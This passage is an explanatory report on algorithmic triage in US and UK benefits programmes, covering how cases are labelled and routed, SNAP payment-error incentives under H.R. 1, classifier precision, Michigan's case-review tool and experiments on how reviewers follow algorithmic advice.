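# Human Oversight of Algorithmic Triage in Public Benefits: How Cases Are Routed and How the Criteria Can Be Audited

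## How benefits agencies sort cases and who reviews them

Algorithmic triage in public benefits is the use of software to sort applications and payments, so that some cases pass quickly and others get close attention from staff. The software may be a short list of rules, a statistical model that produces a score, or a language model that reads documents. It labels a case, for example as "high risk", "complex" or "urgent", and the label determines the case's route. On the fast track, the agency settles the case automatically or with minimal human checking. On full review, a member of staff examines the evidence before a decision. Sending a case to full review because of its label is called a referral. A routing criterion is any rule, input, score or threshold that helps determine the label. Many of these criteria are older and more ordinary than anything an agency would call AI.

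Most of the examples come from four programmes. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps) gives low-income households in the US money for groceries, and *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) puts the number of recipients at roughly 36 million. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees SNAP, but 53 agencies, one each for the states, the District of Columbia, Guam and the US Virgin Islands, deal with applicants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) and Related Nutrition Programs in P.L. 119-21* (2025). States also run Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and unemployment insurance, so dozens of US agencies buy their own software and set their own criteria. In the UK, a single national department, the Department for Work and Pensions, runs Universal Credit, the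 main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, so a change to one model can affect claimants across the country.

### One application, from form to appeal

A supermarket cashier with two children and irregular hours, for example, might apply for SNAP by filling in an online form and uploading photographs of her payslips. Software turns the photographs into text and checks the form for blank answers. The agency also does its first sorting at this stage, which doesn't require a model. Federal rules give households with almost no income or cash their benefits within seven days instead of the usual thirty, so the agency has to identify those households at the start.

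The agency then verifies the wages on the form against employer and government records. The figures disagree because the cashier's hours have changed since the last quarter. Someone has decided how big a mismatch must be before it goes to a caseworker or prompts a letter asking for more proof, and that cutoff is a routing criterion. Small discrepancies, such as slightly different incomes on two aid applications, can push eligible people out of a programme, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*.

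A caseworker then decides whether the household qualifies and for how much. Software may check the draft decision before approval, as a case-reading tool in Michigan does. It may also propose the decision or, in fast-tracked cases, make it. How much automation is sensible depends on the issue. In unemployment insurance, an adjudicator mainly decides whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether the job ended through no fault of the claimant's. Wage records can often establish earnings, but deciding why a job ended may require weighing two people's conflicting accounts.

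Agencies keep sorting cases after they start paying benefits. In Nevada, a system gives potential errors in SNAP cases a risk score, and caseworkers review the highest scores first. Some months later, the cashier must show that she still qualifies, which SNAP agencies call recertification. Medicaid agencies try to renew people's coverage using data they already hold and ask for documents only when the data aren't enough. Some people therefore don't have to do anything, while others can lose coverage if they miss a letter. If an agency refuses or cuts the cashier's benefit, she can appeal, and hearing offices also have to sort their queues.

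Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, rank uses like these by their probable influence on the outcome. Text recognition is near the bottom, followed in ascending order by document summaries, error checks on draft decisions, grouping cases to set the order of work, chatbots, fraud flags, preliminary decisions and, at the top, full automation. They argue that safeguards should grow with influence, because heavy procedure around a blank-form check, for example, uses up staff time that every claimant needs. Backlogs strengthen this argument. States paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic, but the figure fell below 60% when applications surged.

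Still, the scale measures only influence on the outcome, and a label also affects how long a case takes. Grouping cases for scheduling ranks in the middle of the scale, below the chatbot. For a household with no money for food, its place in the queue may matter most. If a correct approval comes in March instead of January, the household has to find another way to get two months of groceries.

### The reviewers

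A reviewer is a staff member who decides a case or checks a proposed decision. Caseworkers do most of this work, though their titles vary (Michigan has "eligibility specialists", unemployment offices have "adjudicators"). They see each case first, and the label affects them most directly because it determines which files they open and in what order.

Quality-control staff later rework a random sample of finished cases to check whether the agency paid the right amount. Because the sample is random, it also includes cases that were never flagged. Appeal judges, called hearing officers in many US agencies, see the narrowest range of cases because they hear only from people who object. Households that received too much have no reason to appeal, and many people who are wrongly refused never do. An agency that measures errors by counting successful appeals will therefore miss a large share of the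 errors its criteria cause.

### Four kinds of label

Staff use different labels to answer different questions, but they can easily overlook the differences when one screen shows every label as a coloured flag or a number.

| Label | Question | Usual consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Is something wrong? | Extra checks | Nevada's error score for SNAP cases |
| Complexity | Does this need judgement? | A more experienced caseworker | A dispute over why a job ended |
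| Urgency | Can this wait? | An earlier decision | Seven-day SNAP for households with almost nothing |
| Need | Who comes first? | A larger share of a scarce service | Arkansas's algorithm for Medicaid home-care hours |

In practice, a system built for one of these purposes often serves another. The simplest cause is that an office has one pool of staff and each caseworker opens one file at a time. Nevada's score estimates where mistakes are likely, which makes it a risk label, but it also sets priority once caseworkers use it to choose their next case. The score doesn't measure how long a household can wait. Being flagged may get a household help sooner, but it delays payment if the agency withholds the money until someone reviews the case.

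Complex cases come to be treated as risky for a different reason. A household with three part-time jobs and a lodger gives an agency more figures to get wrong than a pensioner with one fixed income. A model trained on past errors will tend to give the household a higher risk score, which is reasonable, but a caseworker who sees "high risk" may then treat complicated circumstances as suspicious. Urgency and risk can also conflict, as when the UK department runs a fraud model on requests for Universal Credit advances, the loans that support new claimants until their first payment.

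"Risk" can mean either error or fraud. USDA (2025) states that its main accuracy figure for SNAP is not a measure of fraud. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research and advocacy group that opposes the 2025 cuts, attributes the errors largely to unintentional mistakes, often by the agencies' own staff, in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families and State*. Yet CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026) reports that the administration has characterised the same errors as fraud, waste and abuse. A caseworker who adopts that view will treat a flag for a probable calculation error as an accusation of fraud.

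### What H.R. 1 makes states pay for

Much of the present rush in the US comes from H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. The federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits in every state, but the law will require states with too many payment errors to pay a share.

The payment error rate is the dollar value of a state's overpayments plus its underpayments, divided by the total benefits it pays. The rate is an estimate from the quality-control sample (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States*, 2026), and it leaves out errors below a small dollar threshold. The statute (FindLaw copy) capped that threshold at $37 for fiscal 2014 and adjusts it each year with the cost of a basic food basket. For fiscal 2025, USDA (2026) announced a national rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, down from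 10.93% the year before.

The charges appear in section 2013 of Title 7 of the US Code, which PolicyRisk's *Establishment of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* reproduces. A state with a rate below 6% pays nothing. From 6% to just under 8% it pays 5% of its benefit costs, from 8% to just under 10% it pays 10%, and at 10% or more it pays 15%. (The 2025 overview from the Congressional Research Service gives 5% as the starting point in its summary, but its own table has the correct 6%.)

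Under these steps, a small increase in errors can double a state's bill. Suppose a state issues $1 billion in benefits, overpays by $60 million and underpays by $15 million. Its error rate is 7.5%, and it owes $50 million. Another $5 million in errors would raise the rate to 8% and the bill to $100 million. Because the rate comes from a sample, chance can also push a state over a threshold. In *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) find that chance alone will make a state's share vary considerably from year to year. Using the fiscal 2025 figures, Brookings, the think tank that published their analysis, counts 35 states that may have to pay: six at 5%, 16 at 10% and 13 at 15%.

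Under current law, the payments begin on 1 October 2027, the first day of fiscal 2028. For that year a state may choose its rate from fiscal 2025 or 2026, and afterwards USDA must use the rate from three years earlier. A rate of about 13.33% or more in fiscal 2025 delays a state's payments to fiscal 2029, and a rate that high in fiscal 2026 delays them to fiscal 2030. As a result, a state just below that threshold can owe 15% while a state with a higher rate owes nothing yet.

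*Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026) reports that the leaders of the two agriculture committees released a farm bill on 6 December 2026 that would delay the charges until fiscal 2030. The bill is not yet law. If it fails, the cases that caseworkers decide this winter, in fiscal 2027, will determine the charges for fiscal 2030 because of the three-year lag.

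The payment error rate does not count wrongful denials of eligible families (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2026). USDA tracks those in a separate measure, and Martin and colleagues cite its finding that nearly half of SNAP denials in 2022 were incorrect or came without proper notice. The cost-sharing rule does not charge states for wrongful denials, so a state that tunes its risk labels to the payment error rate has a much stronger financial reason to review cases it is about to approve than cases it is about to deny.

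### Why triage is spreading now

The same law raises the age limit for SNAP's work requirement from 54 to 64 and ends parents' exemption once their youngest child turns 14. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) also lists the end of exemptions for veterans, homeless people and some young adults who have left foster care. People subject to the requirement who cannot show 20 hours a week of work or an approved activity get only three months of benefits in three years. Caseworkers therefore have more hours to verify and more exemptions to check in each case. Axios expects stricter work rules and more frequent renewals to reach Medicaid in 2027, and reports that states are already using AI for some of the extra tasks.

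Triage has grown even though the number of SNAP recipients has fallen. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress' SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* (2026) reports that more than 5 million people have lost SNAP since the law passed. Each case now takes more work, and since 1 October 2026 states have had to cover 75% of SNAP's administrative costs, up from about half. The law has made it more expensive for states to hire more caseworkers, which is the obvious way to reduce mistakes, while also raising the penalty for getting cases wrong.

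Software looks cheap by comparison. Nevada spent about $1 million on its system and West Virginia nearly $900,000 on the same product, while Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning. SAS, the company that sells the Nevada system, reports that it helped caseworkers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months. This figure comes from the vendor and counts only overpayments. But for a state that faces a charge in the tens or hundreds of millions, even a modest tool could pay for itself by moving its error rate across one of the steps. States face practical obstacles to adopting these tools. Marketplace's *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors* (2026) describes state computer systems that are decades old, and new tools need federal permission and staff training.

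Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all describe their systems as aids to caseworkers, who keep the final decision. Even if caseworkers make every decision, the software's criteria determine which cases they examine, so oversight has to cover the criteria as well as the decisions. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications, 80 of which contain a serious mistake, and has time to examine only 100 properly. The software picks 100 applications, including 30 of the 80 with mistakes. Staff may catch all 30, and a caseworker may sign all 1,000 decisions, but the other 50 applications with mistakes will be decided without a proper examination. Meanwhile, 70 households with nothing wrong will have waited for a check they did not need.

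## How a case gets its label

The choice of 100 applications out of 1,000 begins before the software produces a label. The agency decides which data the software can access and which facts (the inputs) it extracts from them. A rule, a statistical model or a language model turns the inputs into a result. A threshold then divides the results into two groups, each with its own route. An error at any of these steps can produce a wrong label, but the caseworker usually sees only the last step.

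### From payslip to route

Suppose the cashier who applied for SNAP has uploaded payslips that show $1,450 for October. Her employer's wage record, filed with the state, shows $5,400 for July to September. The software divides the quarterly figure by three to get $1,800 a month, subtracts the $1,450 on her form and stores the $350 difference as an input. Other inputs might be the size of her household, the number of jobs she has and the age of her newest document. The inputs don't include the reason for the difference, a cut in her hours, and no later step can recover it.

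A hand-written rule might refer every case in which two income figures differ by more than 10%. A statistical model might combine the difference with the other inputs and give the case a score of 0.31, but someone has to pick a cutoff before that score can be used to label the case. A language model might compare the payslips with the wage record and report that they conflict. Someone still has to decide whether a conflict of this size matters, and that decision sets a threshold even if nobody writes it down as a number.

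The cashier's two figures differ by 19% because they describe different months, and both are correct. Under the 10% rule, her application still goes to a caseworker, or she gets a letter asking for more proof.

### Hand-written rules

Some of the tools for finding risky cases are little more than lists. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service has published case studies of six states' tools, including a screening checklist in Kansas and a case review list in Connecticut. Rules are useful because staff can read them, argue about them and predict how they will apply to a given file. Their usual weakness is that they are crude, as with the cashier. A rule can also misstate the law, which leads to the same mistake in every case where it is applied.

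Some state Medicaid systems had a fault of this kind in their automatic renewals, which rely on data the state already holds. In August 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, warned states that these systems were testing the eligibility of whole households instead of each person. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) explains why this most often hurt children. In most states the income limit for adults is 133% of the federal poverty level or lower, while the median limit for children, under Medicaid or the related Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), is 255%.

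Suppose a mother and two children have an income at 180% of the poverty level. The state's data show that the children qualify and that the mother probably doesn't. The state should renew the children straight away and ask for information only about the mother. A system that tests the household as a whole can't renew all three, so it sends a form about all three. If the form doesn't come back, the system cancels everyone's coverage, even though the state already had enough information to renew the children's.

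A caseworker who opened such a file would have found a missing form, which is an ordinary reason to end coverage. Someone could have reviewed hundreds of these cancellations one at a time without suspecting the rule. Some states didn't suspect it either. GAO's *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, reports that Illinois had not interpreted federal guidance as requiring a separate test for each person and had programmed its system accordingly. In response to the federal letter, NAMD, the association of state Medicaid directors, said the issue had not emerged before.

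Three weeks after the letter, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) gave the first federal count, reporting that 30 states had the fault and that nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back. GAO later reported that 29 states had the fault and that about 420,000 people lost coverage in 28 of them. The remaining state corrected the problem before anyone lost coverage. Fifteen states each reinstated fewer than 5,000 people, while two each reinstated more than 50,000.

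CMS ordered the affected states to stop cancelling at-risk people's coverage over missing forms, restore lost coverage back to the date of cancellation and repair their systems. Until a state finished the repair, it had to use a stopgap, such as having staff find and renew the eligible members of each household by hand. Finding the error took one letter, but removing it from state computer systems has taken much longer. Everyone in the count had coverage again by January 2024, according to GAO, but in April of that year some states were still relying on manual renewals. CMS has given all states until 31 December 2026 to comply with all federal renewal requirements.

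### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from past cases which inputs tend to go with a particular outcome. Its weights come from those cases, so nobody decides how many points a second job should add. The contractor Maximus sells a tool of this type for SNAP. According to the company's own account, *Accuracy Assistant helps states improve the accuracy of benefit issuance*, the tool uses patterns in historical errors, along with state rules, to build an error risk profile for each case.

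Such a model is limited by gaps in the past cases it learned from. If caseworkers used to check self-employed applicants more closely than others, the old files will contain more confirmed errors for the self-employed, whether or not they made more. This is called the selective labels problem, and it arises because the agency knows the true outcome only for the cases someone reviewed. A change in the law creates another gap. For instance, a model that learned from cases before SNAP's work requirement changed has no examples of mistakes in applying the new rules.

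Universal Credit claimants in Britain write to their case managers through an online journal, sending about 2 million messages a month. A small share of the messages suggest that the writer is at risk of harm. *Urgent Journal Messages*, a transparency record from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a model that tries to identify these messages so that the writers can get help. The model is one of the better-documented classifiers in benefits.

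The software searches each message for certain words and phrases. Each has a weight, and a standard method called logistic regression converts the weights into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here s is a constant plus the weights of all the listed phrases that appear in the message. To use invented numbers, if the constant is −5, a message with no listed phrases gets a probability below 1%. Two phrases with weights of 3 and 2.5 raise s to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. If the probability is above the threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's dashboard. The model uses only the text of the message, not other information such as whether the claimant's payment stopped last week. DWP accepts this limitation because it reduces the amount of sensitive information the tool handles.

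In 2024 the model had a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7%. According to PublicTechnology's report on the tool, this means that about 15 of every 100 flagged messages were truly urgent, and that the model flagged about four-fifths of all truly urgent messages.

Case managers still read unflagged messages as part of their normal work, and they can add or remove flags, so a missed message is read later than it should be but is still read. Under the old process, specialist staff added flags by hand, which took more than 24 hours. Low precision is acceptable here because a false flag means a case manager reads a harmless message sooner than necessary.

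The weaker part of the model is its training data. DWP used 53,635 urgent messages and a random sample of about 5.35 million others, separated by the specialists' old flags. But the specialists had flagged only messages that contained particular keywords. An urgent message that used other words could go into the training data as non-urgent, so the model partly learned to reproduce the old keyword list. If DWP also measured recall against flags of this kind, the 79.7% figure leaves out urgent messages that the keywords missed, and true recall is lower. DWP also lists non-standard spelling as a source of wrong predictions, which is worrying in a tool for people who may be writing in distress or in a second language.

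### Language models that read documents

Rules and classifiers need facts in a fixed form, such as an amount or a date, but a language model can start from a photographed payslip or a landlord's letter. *Inside the AI agent that gets benefits to people faster*, by Rachapudi and Knospe, describes a system that does this for households seeking help with winter energy bills. Both authors work for Promise, which sells the system and is the source of all the figures.

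Promise uses a language model to read the documents, interpret the context and apply the programme's rules. Conventional code calculates the income and looks up the limit, so the model can't invent a sum. Straightforward applications go ahead at once, with a human reviewer validating the result, and "complex and borderline" ones go to full review. Rachapudi and Knospe report that the agent takes less than two minutes per case, compared with five to ten for a trained reviewer, and that a human review costs four times as much. In its first month the agent handled nearly 14,000 applicants, including those with incomplete documents and those it referred to staff.

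Keeping the arithmetic in ordinary code is a good design choice, but it doesn't protect against a misread document. A payslip of $700 every two weeks comes to $18,200 a year. If the language model reads it as weekly, the code will correctly multiply $700 by 52 and return $36,400. The household may then seem far over the limit instead of close to it. Closeness to the limit is one of the things that would send a case to full review, so the misreading can make the case look easy as well as produce the wrong answer.

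The company's accuracy comparison is also hard to interpret. Rachapudi and Knospe report a "precision" above 96% for the agent in quality checks, against about 90% for human reviewers, but they don't define the term or say whether both figures cover the same cases. If the agent handles the routine applications and people handle the difficult ones, the agent should score higher even if it is no better at the work.

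They attribute the agent's advantage to consistency, since reviewers who handle 40 cases a day can reach different results from the same documents. That is a problem for claimants, but consistency only helps if the interpretation is right, and the household test in Medicaid consistently applied a wrong one.

### What counts as complex

Software can't measure how hard a legal question is, so designers use signs it can detect, usually missing documents, conflicting records, irregular income and a recent change in the household. The Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid's 2026 *Use Case Best Practice Guide* recommends clarification or human review when key data are missing, outdated or in conflict. Its contributors came from clinics, insurers, technology firms and other organisations. In one example, wage data that are absent or 60 days old produce the label "Data Uncertain – Review Required", and nobody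 loses coverage until a person has reviewed the file. The guide also suggests that software look for irregular income from gig work.

Maximus similarly attributes SNAP errors to missing data and to documents that contradict each other, such as wage stubs that differ slightly from the income an applicant reported.

These signs are sensible grounds for caution, and the guide says that missing data must never lead to a denial by default. But they describe the condition of the file rather than how hard the case is to decide. The cashier's case has two of them, conflicting records and irregular income, yet a recent payslip or a phone call to the store would settle the legal question of what she earns now. Her records conflict because the state's wage records come in quarterly, a problem that will keep affecting people whose hours vary but not those on a fixed salary.

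GAO found a larger example in Medicaid renewals. CMS determined that 26 states were not attempting automatic renewal for certain groups, such as people with disabilities or people over 65. In some states, their files were in older computer systems that weren't connected to the systems holding the necessary information. These enrollees could therefore be asked for documents that other people didn't have to provide. Some of the extra difficulty was legal, because eligibility for these groups may depend on assets or medical details that don't matter for others. But the missing connection was purely the agency's problem, and it created extra paperwork for the people who had the most trouble answering letters.

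The opposite mistake is to treat a tidy file as an easy case. Medicaid has several grounds for eligibility, and a state must consider all of them before it ends someone's coverage. CMS officials told GAO that Arkansas had failed to do this for certain enrollees after their circumstances changed. A man whose wages rise above the limit for his current group, for example, might still qualify because of a disability. If his wage records are recent and consistent, a complexity score based on data problems would rate his case as simple, even though it needs a caseworker who knows the other grounds and thinks to ask about them.

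To separate the two, the agency can ask whether the label would disappear if it had last week's data. If so, it needs a better data connection or a quick call to the claimant. Sending the case to its most experienced caseworker would leave that person less time for the man in the second example.

The guide also proposes routing cases by eligibility confidence. Cases at 95% or more would get streamlined approval, those between 80% and 94% would go to a person for confirmation, and those below 80% would be labeled "unclear, more information needed". The guide lists these tiers among community ideas, without test results, and an agency would have to settle at least two things before using them.

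The percentages are reliable only if the software is well calibrated, so that about 95 of every 100 cases with a score of 95% are eligible. And if the score is the estimated chance that someone qualifies, a household with no wage data and a household with a salary far over the limit could both fall below 80%, even though they need very different treatment.

The lowest tier also leads to a request for information rather than directly to a caseworker, which is risky for an eligible family. *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* (Huguelet and Llobrera, Center on Budget and Policy Priorities) summarises a study of about ten years of records from one state, where the agency denied 35% of new SNAP applications for procedural reasons. Those households didn't complete the process, but they may still have been eligible. If the software sends a letter in the most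 doubtful cases and refers only the moderately doubtful ones to a person, the families with the worst data get the least help.

### Rare faults and limited staff

When a fault is rare, most referrals can be false even if the inputs are good and the model is decent. Suppose an agency has 100,000 cases and 2% contain the fault. Its tool catches 70% of the faulty cases (1,400) and wrongly flags 10% of the rest (9,800).

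| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Fault absent | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,200 | 88,800 | 100,000 |

The precision is 1,400 divided by 11,200, or 12.5%, so seven of every eight referrals are false. The tool correctly classifies 90% of the households that have nothing wrong, but there are so many of these households that the remaining 10% outnumber the faulty cases almost five to one.

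The general formula is

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of cases with the fault, r is the share of faulty cases the tool catches and f is the share of sound cases it wrongly flags. The formula also shows where improvement would pay off. If the tool caught every faulty case, precision would rise only to about 17%. If it wrongly flagged 5% of sound cases instead of 10%, precision would rise to about 22%. A vendor that advertises only a high catch rate is therefore leaving out the number that matters most to households with nothing wrong.

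Now suppose that staff can review only 5,000 cases. If the tool gives a plain yes or no, the office might choose 5,000 of the 11,200 flagged cases at random. On average, it would find 625 faulty cases and make 4,375 false referrals. The other 1,375 faulty cases would go unreviewed, including 775 that the tool had flagged. Choosing 5,000 cases at random from the full caseload would find only about 100 faulty ones, so a tool with low precision can still be useful.

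With a score, the office can do better by reviewing the highest-scoring cases first and stopping when it runs out of staff. Suppose 11,200 cases score above 0.40 and 5,000 score above 0.62, and the office can review 5,000. The working threshold becomes 0.62, and a household with a score of 0.55 goes on the fast track. If several caseworkers leave and the office can review only 3,000 cases, the threshold rises again. If the legislature pays for overtime, it falls. Staffing sets the threshold in each case, while the household's circumstances and the law stay the same.

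An agency with limited staff can't review every case, and the Medicaid guide sensibly recommends queues that suit realistic staffing levels. But if staffing sets the cutoff at 0.62, the agency shouldn't describe that score as the point at which a case becomes risky, or treat a score of 0.55 as evidence that a case has no problems. For some decisions, a staffing cutoff makes no sense. The guide calls for a trained caseworker to make the final determination before any adverse action, so the number of proposed denials should determine the number of reviewers.

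The harm from a false referral depends on what happens while the case waits. DWP's message model has a precision close to the one in this example, and its false flags take a little staff time. If a SNAP office withholds payment until a caseworker checks each flagged case, thousands of households with nothing wrong will wait for grocery money. An agency can't judge whether 12.5% is acceptable without knowing if its flags delay payment.

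In States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, said that real fraud is uncommon, so developers have little good data for building a detector. The results, she said, include many false positives and false negatives. Payment errors are more common than fraud, so it is important to know which of the two a tool is supposed to find.

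### The target of Michigan's case reader

The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) uses AI and rule-based indicators to review SNAP cases before the state approves them. It runs on Google's Vertex AI platform. David Knezek, the chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told state senators in March 2026 that MiCARA would let the department scan every case and concentrate on those most likely to add to the payment error rate. He also said the department could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although the payment error rate doesn't measure fraud.

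Michigan has a strong reason to focus on its payment error rate. McClallen (2026), in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*, reports a rate of 9.89% for fiscal 2025 and a possible charge of $300 million. The article appeared in a news service published by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. If the rate rose by about a tenth of a percentage point to 10%, the state's share of benefit costs would increase from 10% to 15%, which could raise its bill by about half. Michigan is spending $37.5 million to lower the rate, including $12 million for IT and $10 million for staff and overtime.

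Even within this target, a tool can prioritise the number of errors or their dollar value, and neither measures which households have harder cases. Knezek said that households of one or two people account for the most errors, while larger households account for the largest errors in dollars. The payment error rate counts dollars, so a tool that follows it closely will favour large households for review. A tool that tries to correct as many cases as possible will send more people who live alone to review.

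According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), Knezek told the senators that the department had completed 17,500 of these reads in three months and that, in about 1,500 of them, the tool had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $100 per read. These errors are only potential because a person must confirm a flag before it counts as an error. Blake reports that the state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case incorrectly, so outsiders can't calculate its precision.

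The larger problem is that the payment error rate leaves out wrongful denials. State of Michigan's *SNAP Payment Error Rate (PER)* explains that the state samples households participating in SNAP and checks what it paid them. A family that the agency wrongly turned away can't be in that sample. Quality-control staff at MDHHS, the department that runs the programme, also review whether denials, terminations and suspensions were correct, but the results don't affect the federal charge.

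A model trained to predict payment errors would therefore have no examples of wrongful denials to learn from. A language model told to look for overpayments and underpayments would not be directed to look for them either. ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), a letter to the department, raises concern about the incentive to deny. It asks for the tool's criteria for flagging cases, any records of false or fabricated output, and the tool's error rates for people with limited English or unusual documents. The concern has some local precedent, since Michigan's earlier unemployment system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud.

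The incentive doesn't prove that MiCARA causes wrongful denials. A careful reading of a file could correct a mistake in the family's favour, and underpayments count towards the error rate. But the state could meet its target without finding out whether MiCARA causes wrongful denials. Suppose a caseworker is about to approve $440 a month for a household that should get $340, and a colleague is about to deny a family that should get $500. Correcting the first decision keeps a $100 error off the state's record. Correcting the second gives the family $500 a month for food but barely changes the error rate.

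## What reviewers are shown and how it changes their decisions

A caseworker who opens the cashier's file because software flagged it will probably read it differently from one who opens it as the next file in the pile, even though the payslips and wage record are the same. The agency decides whether the caseworker's screen shows a score, a flag, a flag with reasons, or no sign that a system chose the case.

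### Four screens for the same file

Researchers have named several ways that information on a screen can mislead reviewers. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or opinion one sees, even after learning more. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice only when it fits a stereotype.

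Suppose the caseworker phones the cashier, who explains that her hours were cut. A caseworker with automation bias would still believe the flag and treat her income as misreported. One who anchors on a high score might accept the explanation but ask for more payslips than usual. One who adheres selectively would believe the flag only if the cashier belonged to a group the caseworker already distrusted.

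| Display | What the reviewer can check | Bias it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | Whether the file seems to fit a high or low number | Anchoring on the number |
| Flag without reasons | The whole file, with no starting point | Automation bias, and a search for anything that might justify the flag |
| Flag with reasons | Whether the stated facts are right and matter legally | Attention to the stated problem only, and selective adherence |
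| No sign of selection | The whole file, on its own evidence | The reviewer's ordinary habits and prejudices |

Studies of reviewers usually test one or two of these displays, so the comparison rests partly on reasoning.

A score of 0.62 is hard to dispute because it contains no claim about the household. A caseworker may read it as a 62% chance of a mistake when it only sets the case's place in the queue. A bare "high risk" flag also gives her the wrong expectation if she doesn't know how many flags are false. If she looks long enough, she will find something, since a household with two children and irregular work hours always has a figure that needs explaining.

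Giving the caseworker reasons makes her check much quicker. If the screen shows "$1,800 a month in wage records, $1,450 on payslips", she can see that one figure is a quarterly average and make a phone call. But she may also check nothing else. If the agency has forgotten to deduct the cashier's childcare costs, the cashier's benefit will be too low, and a reason about wages draws the caseworker's attention away from that mistake.

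### Experiments on following advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested the common worry that people defer to computers, in a Dutch study that did not involve benefits. They gave 605 people a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm. People could still have trusted both kinds of advice too much.

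A second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc didn't find this selective adherence when they repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They ran that study soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which they suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the bias may return as memories of the scandal fade.

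Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, found a related pattern among Dutch police officers given advice from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed advice that matched their professional intuition, and adding an explanation did not affect their trust. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes explanations will fix the problem, but an explanation can help a caseworker catch an error, such as the mismatched months in the cashier's file, without changing how much she trusts the software.

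In a much larger experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. This evidence also comes from outside public benefits, but the experiment directly tests whether human oversight stops a discriminatory system.

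The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. They then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

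Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. The reasons shown on screen were unusually detailed, with an overall grade for each applicant and a plus or minus beside each characteristic. The researchers also told the group with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

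The warning didn't make the professionals using the generic system more sceptical of it than the others were of the fair one. Working alone, the professionals had favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic system, they discriminated against women, and their choices also shifted against Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, because the professionals followed the grades only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the system. Their own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices as much with a system as without one.

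A grade that influences reviewers only slightly can still do harm if it always favors the same group. Suppose reviewers choose between a man and a woman in 100 evenly matched pairs, and a grade that always favors the man raises the number of times they choose him from 50 to 55. Men then get ten more places than women, even though reviewers disagree with the system in 45 cases. An agency that checks only for reviewers who always agree with the system would miss this bias.

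HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an American hiring experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, so merit gave little reason to choose among them. Participants' choices came to mirror the bias in the recommendations.

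In its summary for the Commission, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for the kind of oversight it tested, but its design gave the professionals little chance to do better. The researchers deliberately gave the models only information that the professionals could also see, so a professional could add a preference to the grade but had no extra facts about the applicant and couldn't ask for any.

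### Field evidence from child protection

Child protection offices have an advantage over laboratories for studying reviewers, since their staff decide real cases and usually have information that the software lacks. The consequences of a mistake are very different from those in benefits offices, but both kinds of office receive more cases than they can examine and have to sort them quickly. A hotline takes reports of suspected abuse or neglect, and a team of caseworkers decides within minutes which families to investigate.

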